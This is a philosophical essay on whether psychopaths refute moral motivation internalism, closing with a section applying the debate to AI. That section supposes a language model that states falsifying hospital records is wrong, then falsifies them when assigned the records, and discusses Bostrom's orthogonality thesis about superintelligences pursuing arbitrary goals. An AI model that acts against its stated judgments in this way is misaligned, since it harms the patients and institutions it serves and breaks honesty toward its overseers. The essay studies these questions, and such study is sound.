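According to Smith's *practicality requirement*, anyone who judges it right to do something in certain circumstances is either motivated to do it in those circumstances or practically irrational. The philosopher Chris Zarpentine explains that Smith takes his idea of full rationality from Bernard Williams, for whom a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Smith adds that deliberating correctly includes trying to bring one's desires under general principles, which can create new desires and destroy old ones. For example, a woman who wants to help her neighbours may notice that strangers need help for the same reasons, and come to want to help them too.

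Someone can fall short of full rationality without being irrational. Williams imagines a man who orders a gin and tonic and drinks the petrol that the barman hands him instead. He falsely believes it is gin, but he isn't irrational to drink it. By contrast, if the robber judges the robbery wrong, then on Smith's view he believes that a fully rational version of himself would want to leave the pensioner alone. He has no such desire, so he is irrational by his own standards, however good he is at planning or arithmetic.

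### Nichols's challenge to rationalism

Smith is also a *moral rationalist*: he thinks moral requirements are requirements of reason. Rationalism is a claim about morality, while internalism is a claim about people who make moral judgments, and a philosopher can accept either without the other. Jesse Prinz thinks moral judgments depend on emotions, so he isn't a rationalist, but he thinks psychopaths are evidence for internalism. A rationalist could be an externalist if she thought that reason forbids robbery but that a coherent person could recognize this without being motivated to act on it. Smith, however, derives his internalism from his rationalism, so an objection to one may threaten the other.

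Shaun Nichols, who also ran the survey about John, argued that psychopaths are a problem for rationalists. Wonderly, in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, describes an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Psychopaths have trouble telling moral wrongs from breaches of convention, so their moral judgment is defective.
2. They seem to reason as well as other people do. Small children and many people with severe cognitive disabilities can draw the distinction, so it can't require much reasoning.
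3. Psychopaths do have a defect of feeling.

Therefore their moral defect is probably one of feeling, which rationalists can't easily explain.

The evidence for (1) is weaker than Nichols assumed, since later studies only partly support Blair's finding. Externalists should also be wary of (1), because they need psychopaths to make genuine moral judgments. But (2) matters for Smith whatever we think of (1). If psychopaths reason as well as anyone, it's hard to blame their indifference on irrationality. Kennett concludes in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?* (2006) that rationalism is compatible with the evidence. She and Heidi Maibom argue that psychopaths reason badly about what to do.

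### Learning from punishment

Maibom relies on Kant's principle that anyone who wills an end also wills whatever means are necessary and in his power. She thinks psychopaths break this principle in laboratory tasks. *Instrumental rationality in psychopathy* (Jurjako and Malatesti 2016) describes those tasks in detail.

In 1957 David Lykken had people work through a "mental maze" of 20 decision points. At each point they chose between four levers. One lever took them to the next point, and one of the three wrong levers gave them an electric shock. Over repeated trials people can learn to avoid the shocks, but psychopaths continued to choose the levers that shocked them more often than the comparison group did.

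Joseph Newman and his colleagues used a card game in 1987. Players began with ten chips and could play up to 100 cards, one at a time, or stop whenever they liked. They won a chip for an ace or a picture card and lost one for a number card. Losing cards became 10 percentage points more common after every ten cards, until by the end no card could win. If one of the first ten cards loses, two of the next ten, and so on, players finish with these amounts:

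| Cards played | Won | Lost | Chips at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 50 | 35 | 15 | 30 |
| 70 | 42 | 28 | 24 |
| 100 | 45 | 55 | 0 |

A sensible player stops around halfway, but psychopaths tended to keep playing after they had started losing. They also lost more than other people in the four-deck game that Damasio's patient Elliot played badly.

Maibom infers that psychopaths fail to will the means to their own ends. She also points to their narrow attention and inflated view of their abilities. She thinks these faults also explain their moral failings, because acting morally involves fitting one's intentions to their foreseeable consequences and to principles one could apply to everybody.

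Jurjako and Malatesti object that a person is irrational only if he ignores means that he knows about. A colour-blind man who can't see that the winning cards have changed from yellow to red will keep losing, but he isn't irrational. According to the two leading theories, psychopaths similarly miss information about punishment, either because they attend too closely to their goal or because they don't register the punishment emotionally.

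Results from modified versions of the tasks support this. In the card game, psychopaths did as well as other people when they could see their winnings and had to pause before each choice. They also learned normally to avoid punishment when there was no reward to pursue. In one attention test, where people had to respond to a letter and ignore the letters around it, psychopaths were less distracted than others if a cue first showed them where to look.

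This is a good reply to Maibom. If a psychopath stops at a sensible point once he has to pause and look at his chips, he can evidently choose means to his ends. Jurjako and Malatesti suggest asking psychopaths to comment aloud as they play. Some patients with VM damage said "they've switched!" when the winning choice changed, but kept making the old choice. If psychopaths did the same, missing information couldn't explain their mistake.

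But even if the experiments did show that psychopaths are irrational, they wouldn't explain the robber's indifference. He judges that the robbery is wrong, so he isn't missing the relevant information. Perhaps he stops thinking about this once he sees the pensioner's purse. In that case, making him pause and consider whether it's wrong should produce some reluctance, just as pausing helped psychopaths in the card game. If he thought about it carefully and still didn't care, narrow attention wouldn't be the explanation.

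### Shifting goals and missing feelings

Kennett draws more on how psychopaths live. Wonderly illustrates Kennett's point: a psychopath may decide to become a professional athlete and by evening prefer to be a doctor, with no training for either and no plan to get it. Robert Hare describes a man who was going to buy beer for a party when he realised he had forgotten his wallet. He didn't want to walk home, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed the nearest petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant. Kennett and Steve Matthews call this "not just immoral" but "stupid".

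Kennett holds that a rational agent must be able to ask whether a desire gives him a reason to act, and to control himself accordingly, as well as find ways of getting what he wants. Children begin to do this at about the age when they begin to tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, and Kennett suggests that psychopaths' difficulties with both are connected. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because children also learn to jump and to put two words together at about the same age, and nobody thinks that one explains the other.

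She also replies to Nichols that a defect of feeling can be a defect of reason too. Kant thought people need a kind of moral feeling to be receptive to reason at all. Perhaps psychopaths lack respect for reason, or the discomfort most people feel when they notice their own inconsistency. Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, draws on Damasio's work to argue that feelings are involved in responding to rational norms. He thinks this is a better defence of rationalism than tracing psychopaths' behaviour mainly to bad reasoning.

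If Coates is right, Nichols can't infer from psychopaths' shallow emotions that their reason is intact. Whether this helps Smith depends on which feeling is missing. A man who doesn't mind being inconsistent has a fault that should affect his whole life and could well explain why his desires don't match his moral judgments. But if he only lacks concern for pensioners, calling him irrational adds nothing to calling him indifferent to them.

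### Failures of prudence

Jasser thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to the harm that psychopaths do to themselves. She quotes Cleckley's account of a patient called Chester, who particularly disliked being confined. He saw again and again that his behaviour led to confinement, but he never changed. Following Gary Watson, Jasser thinks that psychopaths don't value anything, in the sense that they don't treat any goal as a standard by which to correct themselves. She calls their condition "anormativity", a lack of concern for standards of any kind, including prudence and consistency.

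This is why she wants to widen internalism beyond moral judgments, to judgments of what one ought to do *all things considered*. If psychopaths' trouble extends to all such judgments, they don't show that morality in particular is only loosely connected to motivation.

Some experimental evidence suggests that psychopaths' moral and prudential difficulties go together. In the Wason selection task, people read a rule and decide which of four cards to turn over to find out whether anyone has broken it. If the rule is that anyone using the saw must wear goggles, you should check the person using the saw and the person without goggles. *Psychopaths Are Impaired in Social Exchange and Precautionary Reasoning* reports that psychopathic prisoners did worse than matched prisoners with rules about fair exchange and rules about safety. But the task doesn't test whether people care about the violations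 they are asked to spot.

Jasser's proposal doesn't rescue internalism about moral judgment. The robber may think that robbery is morally wrong but that, all things considered, he ought to rob the pensioner because he needs the money. Her version implies that he will be moved to do so, and leaves open whether his moral judgment moves him at all. She also thinks that psychopaths are largely blind to norms, not just unmoved by norms they recognise, and so doubts that their normative judgments are sincere. That amounts to denying premise (1) of the argument from psychopathy, a premise that Smith's reply was meant to let internalists accept.

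Psychopaths are also more indifferent to some things than to others. Wonderly notes that they sometimes restrain themselves to avoid legal penalties, and asks why their moral deficits seem so much more severe than their rational ones. If the robber thinks he ought to wear a mask, he puts one on, so at least some of his judgments about what he ought to do move him.

### A prudent psychopath

A hypothetical financial adviser called Martin never breaks the law, saves for his retirement and has followed the same career plan for thirty years. He sincerely judges it wrong to sell frightened widows a legal but nearly worthless insurance policy, yet he sells it to them without any reluctance. If someone like Martin is possible, moral indifference doesn't require a general failure of practical reason.

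Kennett and Matthews would doubt that a psychopath is rational. They argue that the abilities people need to hold their lives together over time are the same ones that make them responsive to moral claims. But Wonderly writes that some psychopaths evade prosecution and that a few achieve wealth and power.

Studies that use the PCL-R can't easily settle this. Someone who scored zero on the five lifestyle items and the five antisocial items could score at most 20, well below either of the usual cut-offs, so Martin would never count as a psychopath in these studies. When researchers find that people who score above 30 are impulsive and plan badly, the result is partly due to how they selected those people. A more informative study would recruit people with high scores on the interpersonal and affective items, whatever their record, and test whether they plan badly too.

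Smith could accept that Martin exists but would call him irrational. On Smith's account, Martin believes he wouldn't want to sell the policy if he were fully rational, yet he wants to sell it and has no desire not to. People can be irrational in this way about non-moral matters too, so the charge isn't just another name for moral indifference. A smoker, for example, might believe that she would want to quit if she were fully rational, yet have no desire to.

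But suppose Martin says, "It's wrong to sell this policy. I've thought about it, and I still wouldn't mind selling it if I knew everything and all my desires fitted together." Smith has to reply that Martin doesn't judge it wrong. On this view, no possible psychopath can be a counterexample to the practicality requirement. A psychopath who believes that his fully rational self would be moved is irrational if he isn't moved, and one who doesn't believe this makes no moral judgment. This defense depends entirely on Smith's theory of what moral judgments are, which externalists reject.

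Zavaliy (2012) argues in *On Rational Amoralists* that calling amoral people irrational is "either empirically false, or else, conceptually problematic". Smith faces this dilemma with Martin. Martin isn't irrational if the word means bad at pursuing one's own ends. If it means failing to want what one would want if fully rational, we can't show that he is irrational without first accepting Smith's account of moral judgment.

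Victor Kumar raises a different doubt. He says that moral judgment seems to motivate irrational people as reliably as rational ones. A woman who believes her horoscope and never keeps to a budget may be as reluctant to hurt a stranger as anyone else. This is consistent with Smith's requirement, which doesn't imply that irrational people are unmoved. But if rationality connected moral judgments to motives, we would expect the connection to fail more often in less rational people.

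Smith's defenders could reply that horoscopes and budgets are irrelevant, because the only irrationality that matters is failing to want what one believes one would want if fully rational. They should then look for this failure in psychopaths' attitudes to their own future. If psychopaths often had no desire to save money, despite believing that they would want to if they were thinking straight, their moral indifference might be part of a wider fault. Bad results in a card game don't show that psychopaths fail in this way.

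### Would fully rational people agree?

Zarpentine uses psychopaths against the rationalism that supports Smith's requirement. On Smith's theory, there are moral requirements only if all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. Zarpentine argues:

1. Psychopaths' moral failings come from a defect of feeling, not of reason, so some psychopaths may be fully rational.
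2. Fully rational psychopaths would not come to want what other fully rational people want.
3. So the agreement that Smith's theory needs will not occur.

Therefore either there are no moral requirements or Smith is wrong about what moral requirements are.

Zarpentine finds it more plausible that Smith is wrong. The practicality requirement follows from Smith's claim that our concept of a moral requirement is the concept of a requirement of reason. Without that claim, Smith would need another argument for the practicality requirement.

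Smith might answer that a psychopath's desires are incoherent. Zarpentine replies that they may be coherent and still differ from ours. Smith also can't object that the psychopath lacks true beliefs about what fully rational people would want, because his theory is supposed to explain what makes such beliefs true.

Smith might also accuse the psychopath of intellectual arrogance for trusting his own opinion when almost everybody disagrees. In Smith's view, past agreement about slavery and women's rights is a reason to expect more agreement in future. Zarpentine replies that it can be reasonable to doubt this, since Smith admits that agreement isn't guaranteed. Even if people did come to agree, reason might not be the cause. Richard Rorty thought that people had made moral progress over the last two centuries largely because "sad and sentimental stories" could move them more easily.

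Zarpentine's first step is too quick, because being fully rational in Smith's sense requires having every relevant true belief, and no actual psychopath comes close. If Denham is right that psychopaths don't grasp other people's distress from the inside, they may be missing something relevant. Experiments on actual psychopaths can't show what they would want if they understood that distress. Smith's optimism that fully rational people would agree in what they want is just as hard to test.

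Even if Zarpentine is right that fully rational people would disagree, the practicality requirement could still be true. Smith's theory would then imply that people are mistaken whenever they judge an act wrong, because fully rational people would not all want to avoid it. But people could go on making these judgments, and someone who believed he would want to leave the pensioner alone if he were fully rational would still be inconsistent if he had no desire to do so.

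## Can evidence settle the question without assuming the answer?

Suppose the robber shows no moral motivation in any test anyone can devise, yet still maintains, with no reason to lie, that robbing pensioners is wrong. An externalist will take this to be a moral judgment without a motive and conclude that internalism is false. But she is entitled to call it a moral judgment only if moral judgments don't require motives, which is the point in dispute. An internalist will reply that the robber can't be judging the robbery wrong because he isn't moved, but that reply assumes internalism. Even if the two agreed about everything the robber feels and does, each would keep their original view.

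Kumar (2016), in *Psychopathy and internalism*, argues that both sides of the debate about psychopaths seem to rely on criteria for moral judgment that already favour their own view. Tovar-Bohórquez (2026), in *Introduction to the Emotional Grammar of Psychopaths*, proposes inferring a psychopath's true moral judgments mainly from how he typically behaves. On this proposal, much of what he says about morality is strategic and only reflects his knowledge of other people's norms. But with this method, we could never find a man who judges robbery wrong and regularly robs without reluctance, because each robbery would count as evidence that he doesn't judge it wrong.

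As Eggers points out, internalists can avoid the circle by accepting, for the sake of argument, a conception of moral judgment that leaves motivation out, and then showing that psychopaths' judgments still fall short of it. Externalists could try to show that a psychopath's judgments meet that conception even though the motive is missing. Both sides would need an account of what moral judgment involves apart from any motivation, and neither could choose one just because it gives the answer they want.

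### Witches and whales

Smith thinks philosophers must settle what the concept of moral judgment involves before they look for examples. He compares this to finding out whether there are any witches, which nobody can do without knowing what would count as one. If a witch is a woman with magical powers, women whose neighbours call them witches aren't witches unless they can do magic. Similarly, if the concept of moral judgment includes moving rational people, a rational man who is unmoved isn't making a moral judgment, even if he says he is.

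This helps internalists only if they are right about the concept. And not all words work like "witch". People once thought that whales were fish. When they learned otherwise, they didn't conclude that there were no whales, because they had been talking about the same animals all along. If "moral judgment" works like "whale", researchers can start from typical examples and find out later whether motivation is essential.

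Antti Kauppinen would object that this changes the subject. According to Wilhelm's *Conceptualizing Metaethics*, Kauppinen takes internalism to be a claim that we can know by reflection alone. On this view, anyone who defends a link that only experiments could reveal is an externalist, and experiments have little relevance to the debate. But this is partly a dispute about a label. If research established that a moral judgment consists partly of a motive, the robber could not judge the robbery wrong without being moved. Philosophers who think that moral judgments are ordinary beliefs would then be mistaken, even if nobody could have known it by reflection alone.

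Jesse Prinz doubts that there is a sharp line between studying a concept and studying the thing itself. In *Should Metaethical Naturalists Abandon de dicto Internalism and Cognitivism?* (2015), a reply to Wilhelm, he suggests that concepts are mental representations we use to classify things, and that we improve them as we learn more. On his view, the conceptual truths that matter are the ones that survive this process. If he is right, we can gather evidence before fixing the concept of moral judgment, though we still need a rough idea of where to look.

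### A criterion that leaves motivation out

Kumar treats internalism as a claim about what moral judgment turns out to be, like "water is H2O". To test such a claim, researchers need to be able to identify moral judgments without first asking whether the people who make them are motivated to act on them.

Kumar's solution is that moral judgment is a *natural kind*, a category, like gold or a biological species, that scientists can use to explain and predict things. Koh sets out the argument in *Feeling Good* (2019). Moral judgments help to explain how people behave and how they reason about other subjects. For example, people who think a side effect is bad are more likely to say that someone brought it about intentionally, and people will give up money to punish a cheat.

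Some natural kinds have a strict definition. Anything made of H2O molecules is water, and nothing else is. Species are defined more loosely. Dogs typically have four legs, fur, a good sense of smell and a bark, but a three-legged dog that never barks is still a dog. These features go together because dogs share ancestors and genes. Philosophers call such a group of features a *homeostatic property cluster*. "Homeostatic" means that something keeps the features together, roughly as the body keeps its temperature steady. An animal needs enough of these features to belong to the kind, but not all of them.

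Kumar thinks moral judgment is a cluster of this sort. He relies mainly on research with the moral/conventional task, and concludes that someone who judges an act morally wrong typically thinks of its wrongness as:

- **serious:** worse than breaking an ordinary convention
- **general:** not limited to one place or time
- **independent of authority:** the same whatever a teacher or government permits
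- **objective:** a matter of fact, about which people can be mistaken

If these features form a cluster, people who learn that an act has some of them should expect the others. The psychologist Judith Smetana tested this in 1985 by telling children about acts with nonsense names, such as "piggling". When the children heard that an act was wrong both at home and at school, most of them inferred that it was seriously wrong and would be wrong whatever an authority said. They had no prior knowledge of piggling to rely on, so they seem to have expected the features to go together.

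None of the four features mentions motivation, so Kumar can ask whether psychopaths' judgments have them without first deciding whether internalism is true. He concludes that psychopaths have some grasp of moral concepts, but a weaker one than other people. He bases this largely on Blair's finding that psychopaths distinguish less clearly between moral wrongs and breaches of convention. In his view, their capacity for moral judgment is "neither fully present nor fully absent", and their judgments are *proto moral judgments*.

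Premise (1) of the argument from psychopathy, that psychopaths make moral judgments, would then be neither clearly true nor clearly false, so an unmoved psychopath wouldn't be a clear counterexample to internalism. Kumar still rejects internalism, because he thinks it can't explain why psychopaths have a weak grasp of morality.

### Does moral judgment form a kind at all?

In *Are there “Moral” Judgments?*, Sackris and Larsen (2023) deny that moral judgments are a distinct type of judgment. They argue, as Sackris does in his work on psychopaths, that the brain has no special faculty for making them. In Joshua Greene's studies, for example, areas linked to emotion were more active when people considered pushing a man off a footbridge, and areas linked to reasoning were more active when they considered flipping a switch. Greene later wrote that moral judgment is "not a natural kind at the cognitive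 level".

This would be a serious objection if Kumar thought a single brain process produced all moral judgments. But he identifies them by how people think of the wrongness they attribute to an act, and Sackris and Larsen accept that different processes can have similar products. The brain research does make it harder for Kumar to explain why the four features of moral judgment occur together. Genes and shared ancestry keep a dog's features together, but moral judgment may have no special process that does the same.

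Kumar says that a judgment lacking just one of the features can't refute him, but that clearly moral judgments lacking several would count against his view. Sackris and Larsen also offer counterexamples, such as "You shouldn't smoke". People often say this only because health authorities do, and few treat it as serious enough to knock a cigarette out of someone's hand. But many people who say it are giving advice about health, not morality. Religious rules are better examples. A Mormon may believe that he shouldn't drink coffee because Joseph Smith forbade hot drinks, that the rule applies only to Mormons, and that an occasional cup isn't serious. If he thinks drinking it is morally wrong, his judgment lacks at least two of the features.

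They also argue that some judgments have all four features but aren't moral. One of their examples is Galileo's judgment that the earth goes round the sun. Kumar can reply that his criterion is meant to distinguish among judgments of wrongness, and Galileo wasn't calling anything wrong. It is harder to explain away their example of a four-year-old who thinks she must never touch a hot stove, even in another country and even if an adult says it's fine. She seems to regard this as serious, general, independent of authority and a matter of fact, but her reason is that it would hurt her. Kumar's criterion therefore seems to need a further condition to separate morality from prudence.

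This may not matter much for the argument about psychopaths. Someone who thinks robbing a pensioner is wrong everywhere, whatever the law permits, is not worried about hurting himself. The criterion could be good enough for robbery even if it misclassifies cases involving hot stoves and coffee.

### Is the criterion neutral?

"Serious" can mean two things. In the moral/conventional task, it usually refers to a participant's rating of how bad an act is, which a psychopath can give whether or not he cares. But Sackris and Larsen take Kumar to mean that moral judgments take precedence over other considerations, or are "overriding" in R. M. Hare's sense. If this means that a person gives them priority when he decides what to do, then someone who gives his moral judgments no weight fails the criterion by definition, which favours internalism. Kumar can avoid this by using only the ratings.

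Kumar's four features are neutral, but treating moral judgment as a homeostatic property cluster introduces a less obvious bias towards externalism. No single feature of such a cluster is strictly necessary. If Kumar added motivation to the list, a judgment could lack it and still be a moral judgment, just as a dog can lack a leg. If he leaves it off, a judgment can have all the listed features without motivating, unless they somehow guarantee a motive. Either way, it is hard to see how moral judgments could *necessarily* motivate.

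Internalists could still accept the cluster and propose an explanation for why its four features occur together. Perhaps people regard some acts as seriously wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities permit, because the thought of those acts upsets them, and being upset includes being moved to avoid them. In that case, a judgment that had the four features for some other reason might not be a moral judgment, just as a robot dog with the right shape and bark isn't a dog. This version of internalism includes a testable claim about what causes the four features, so it doesn't simply define unmoved people out of the debate.

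### What the scores imply about a partial grasp

Even if the criterion is sound, Blair's results don't show that each psychopath has a partial grasp of morality. Suppose ten psychopaths average 2 on a version of the task where someone who sees the usual distinction perfectly scores 4 and someone who doesn't see it at all scores 0. All ten might half understand the distinction, or five might understand it perfectly and five not at all, in which case none of them has a partial grasp. By Kumar's criterion, the five who scored 4 could be making full moral judgments. If even one of them were unmoved by such a judgment, he would be a counterexample to unconditional internalism.

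The 2012 study by Aharoni and colleagues makes this possibility more pressing, although Kumar thinks someone with only a partial grasp of morality could pass their test. Prisoners with greater emotional deficits did worse, which supports his view that shallow emotion weakens moral understanding, but this is only a trend across a group.

Someone with only a partial grasp of a concept can also make a full judgment with it. A person who thinks very large sharks are whales has a poor grasp of what a whale is, but when he sees a humpback and says "That's a whale", he still believes that it is a whale. Likewise, if Blair's patients meant what they said about hitting, their judgment had one of Kumar's main features, and their mistakes about conventional rules don't obviously make it a proto moral judgment.

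Some psychopaths may still make borderline judgments. Kumar's description would be a good fit for a man who sincerely calls robbery wrong but has no settled opinion about whether it would be wrong if the law allowed it. It is much less likely to fit all psychopaths.

### Two versions of graded internalism

If judgments can be more or less moral, internalists have to decide what this implies about motivation. Kumar considers two possibilities. *Categorical internalism* is the claim that full moral judgments necessarily motivate, while proto moral judgments need not. *Degree internalism* is the claim that the more fully moral a judgment is, the more it must motivate.

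Let *j* be how fully moral a judgment is, from 0 to 1, and let *m* be the strength of the motive that comes with it. In symbols, categorical internalism is:

□(j = 1 → m > 0)

Degree internalism adds that any judgment with *j* above 0 brings some motive, and that *m* rises with *j* if everything else is equal. That condition is needed because a full moral judgment about stealing a paper clip will move people less than one about murder.

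Kumar thinks neither version explains the evidence. Categorical internalism is compatible with unmoved psychopaths, but it makes the connection between judgment and motivation look mysterious. If a psychopath's grasp of morality slowly improves, he may have no motive at all at *j* = 0.9, yet he must have one at *j* = 1. It is unclear why motivation would suddenly become necessary at that point.

Some internalists answer that if a motive is part of a full moral judgment, it is no surprise that every full moral judgment has one. In the same way, a frame and handlebars become a bicycle when someone adds the wheels. But this answer doesn't explain why people who lack the motive should also be worse at telling moral wrongs, such as hitting, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class, since lacking one part of something doesn't usually damage the other parts.

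Degree internalism avoids the sudden jump, but it predicts that a psychopath with a partial grasp of morality will have some moral motivation. If psychopaths have none, the view is false. It also predicts that patients with VM damage who understand morality as well as other people will be moved by it about as much. Their conduct and flat emotions make this doubtful.

However, nobody has shown that psychopaths have no moral motivation at all. If they have a little, degree internalism fits Larsen's suggestion that both their emotions and their moral judgments are merely weaker than other people's. Researchers could test this by measuring moral understanding and motivation in the same people. If those who best understood the difference between moral and conventional rules were also the most reluctant to take a stranger's money, degree internalism would gain some support. But externalists could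 explain the same result by saying that people who care about others learn more about morality.

### Is emotion part of moral judgment, or how we learn it?

Prinz thinks that psychopaths support internalism. In *Naturalizing Metaethics* (2015) he argues that experiments may eventually settle long-standing disputes about the nature of moral judgment, including whether it essentially involves emotion. His argument for internalism goes roughly like this:

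1. People have emotions when they make moral judgments, and when the emotions disappear, so do the judgments.
2. Emotions are also enough to produce moral judgments.
3. The best explanation is that moral judgments consist at least partly of emotions.
4. Emotions motivate people.

Therefore moral judgments motivate people by their very nature.

Psychopaths are supposed to support (1). Prinz writes that their moral blindness "issues from an emotional blindness" (quoted in Koh). If they made no moral judgments, Prinz would have a good reply to the charge of circularity, because he would have found that moral judgment and emotion disappear together, not just defined moral judgment so that they must. But most of the experiments suggest that psychopaths aren't morally blind, and Kumar thinks they at least make proto moral judgments.

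The step from (1) and (2) to (3) is also open to question. In *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, Eggers (2022) describes it as a move from the claim that emotions are necessary and sufficient for moral judgments to the claim that moral judgments are made of emotions. But two things can always occur together without one being part of the other, as lightning and thunder do. Roskies accepts that moral judgments normally lead to emotions and motives, but thinks the link is causal and could therefore fail. Prinz concedes to Wilhelm that few externalists will be impressed by evidence that moral judgments and emotions always occur together.

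Koh defends another explanation, the philosopher Neil Sinhababu's theory that emotions typically cause both moral beliefs and the motives that go with them. If you feel guilty about lying to a friend, the guilt leads you to believe that lying was wrong and makes you averse to doing it again. The belief and the motive would usually occur together because they have a common source, but either could exist without the other. Sinhababu is therefore an externalist, although he gives emotion nearly as large a role as Prinz does.

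Kumar's own explanation, which comes from Shaun Nichols, is that children need normal emotional reactions in order to *acquire* moral concepts, but adults can *use* the concepts without having those reactions each time. As in Blair's theory, a child who reacts too weakly to other people's distress has more trouble learning how hitting differs from talking in class, and grows up with a weaker grasp of moral concepts. Similarly, someone who learns French by living in France would have learned it badly at home, but she doesn't forget it when she leaves.

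It is hard to decide between these explanations by studying psychopaths, because their emotions have probably been shallow since childhood. People who suffered damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as adults are a better test, since they learned moral concepts before they lost much of their emotion.

| Person | If emotion is part of moral judgment | If emotion is needed only to learn moral concepts |
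|---|---|---|
| Psychopath with shallow emotions since childhood | Makes few moral judgments or none | Has a weak grasp of moral concepts |
| Adult injured in infancy | Makes few moral judgments or none | Has a weak grasp of moral concepts |
| Adult injured after a normal upbringing | Loses moral judgments along with the emotions | Keeps moral judgments |

Elliot, whose moral reasoning was still excellent after his operation, fits the last column better. This favours Nichols's explanation, but not decisively, because philosophers disagree about whether such patients can still tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, the ability that Kumar's criterion depends on. If the injury caused the patients' leniency about failed attempts at murder, emotion probably affects how adults use moral concepts as well as how children learn them. But people who judge attempted murder too leniently may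 still be making moral judgments.

Brain scans of psychopaths have not helped much yet. Blair thinks the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, is partly responsible for their weak reactions to distress. Sackris describes two reviews that pooled brain-imaging studies and had 16 publications in common. One found reduced amygdala activity, but the other, published in 2022, did not. This leaves the supposed cause of psychopaths' weak reactions uncertain, though it doesn't show that their emotions are normal.

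Prinz could also accept that Elliot still makes moral judgments. *The emotional basis of moral judgments* (Prinz 2006) defends the view that ordinary moral judgments motivate by their nature and that any that don't are "parasitic" on those that do. Elliot's present judgments might be parasitic on the ones that used to move him, and a psychopath's judgments might be parasitic on those of the people who taught him moral words. On this reading, Prinz's internalism is much weaker than unconditional internalism, and one unmoved person would not refute it.

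Perhaps this is why Tovar-Bohórquez describes Prinz as an externalist in discussing his 2007 book. The label is a mistake, since Prinz says in that book that psychopathy "provides positive evidence for internalism" (quoted in Koh), and in 2015 he still says his theory commits him to internalism. But the mistake illustrates how hard it can be to tell a weak form of internalism from a form of externalism that gives emotion an important role.

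### Too many unclear terms?

In 2014 Sinnott-Armstrong argued that psychopaths can't refute internalism because too much about the dispute is unclear. Philosophers don't agree on what internalism is. Researchers don't know how to test whether someone lacks the capacity for moral judgment, and it is uncertain who should count as a psychopath. He agreed with externalists that moral judgment and motivation are not internally connected, but rejected their claim that research on psychopaths shows this.

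Two of these problems seem manageable. Philosophers can say which version of internalism they are testing, and the unconditional version is clear enough. They also don't need to agree on a definition of psychopathy, which matters only for deciding where to look for a counterexample. Anyone who makes a moral judgment and is entirely unmoved by it would refute unconditional internalism, whatever their score on the PCL-R.

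The uncertainty about moral judgment is harder to remove, but evidence could still make internalism harder to defend. Imagine researchers find a man who says he himself thinks taking a stranger's money is wrong. He says it is seriously wrong in every country, whatever the law permits, and that people who disagree are mistaken. He gives the stranger's loss as his reason and applies the same reason sensibly to new cases. Yet over thousands of choices between two buttons, he is no less willing to press the one that takes a stranger's money than the other.

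An internalist could still deny that this man makes moral judgments. To avoid circularity, she would have to identify something he lacks besides the motive. She might follow Denham and say that he doesn't grasp the stranger's distress from the stranger's point of view. Researchers could then look for someone who does grasp it that way and is still unmoved. If internalists had to keep adding requirements, and the rejected cases had only the missing motive in common, it would become hard to believe that internalists had any other reason for rejecting them.

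## Artificial systems that state moral judgments

Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, can state that falsifying a hospital's records is wrong, explain why, and then falsify them when given the job of handling them. Journalists have compared artificial intelligence (AI) to psychopaths since at least 2018, and a few philosophers have asked what internalism implies about machines.

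### "All AIs are psychopaths"

Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, asks what could be true about the slogan in her title. She finds that both psychopaths and AI systems, which she calls "amoral calculators", lack moral emotions such as guilt, remorse and compassion but can still work out how to achieve their goals.

The AI systems Nerantzi has in mind are agents that engineers design to achieve whatever goal someone gives them. Her psychopaths are "subclinical". They are callous and manipulative but not impulsive or violent, and are more likely to work in finance than to be in prison. Martin, the hypothetical adviser who sells widows worthless insurance, would be a good example. By choosing this type, Nerantzi avoids the dispute about whether psychopathic prisoners can plan.

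She doesn't take the comparison literally. Psychopaths are conscious and can feel pleasure and pain, but there isn't enough evidence that any AI system is conscious or can feel either. A psychopath doesn't feel guilt but is the kind of being that could. In her view, an AI system has no moral emotions because it has no feelings at all. Psychopaths can also reconsider their goals, whereas an AI agent might only choose how to reach goals that people have set.

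Nerantzi mentions that the connection between moral emotions and moral judgment might support internalism, but her own subject is responsibility. Most legal scholars who discuss the matter deny that an AI system could be criminally responsible, partly because it lacks moral emotions. If that is a good reason, she argues, it should also count in favour of excusing psychopaths, whom courts currently hold responsible. If the courts are right about psychopaths, a lack of moral emotions isn't enough to rule out holding an AI system responsible. Other differences between psychopaths and AI systems might still be reasons not to put an AI system on trial.

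The second of these arguments is stronger than the first. People who deny that AI systems are responsible usually have several reasons, including that punishment is pointless for something that can't suffer. They can reject punishing a machine without deciding whether moral emotions matter, so their confidence about machines is weak evidence about psychopaths.

Nerantzi also relies on the older view that psychopaths are blind to morality. She writes that they treat all wrongs as breaches of convention, but Blair's adult patients treated breaches of convention as moral wrongs. If psychopaths have weak moral emotions rather than none, they are less like machines than the slogan implies.

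### Would a superintelligent machine have to be good?

Internalism has a more direct role in an argument about *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds human intelligence. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, discusses a version from Olle Häggström that goes roughly like this:

1. There are objective moral truths, and it is possible to know them.
2. A superintelligence would therefore know them.
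3. Anyone who judges that she ought to do something is moved to do it.

Therefore a superintelligence would be moved to do what it ought to do.

The first premise is fairly popular. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that there are such truths. The third premise, internalism, divides these specialists almost evenly. Dung adds that realists are probably more inclined than others to be externalists, so fewer philosophers accept the whole combination than one might expect from the separate figures.

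If the argument succeeded, it would undermine what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the *orthogonality thesis*: almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any ultimate goal. A machine might be brilliant and want only to make paperclips, or to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, considers the objection that great intelligence might bring beliefs that motivate by themselves. If Hume was right that beliefs never motivate without a desire, the objection fails immediately. But Bostrom thinks his thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong:

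- The machine might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do.
- It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the motivating beliefs.
- It might be so unlike us that it had nothing we could call beliefs or desires.

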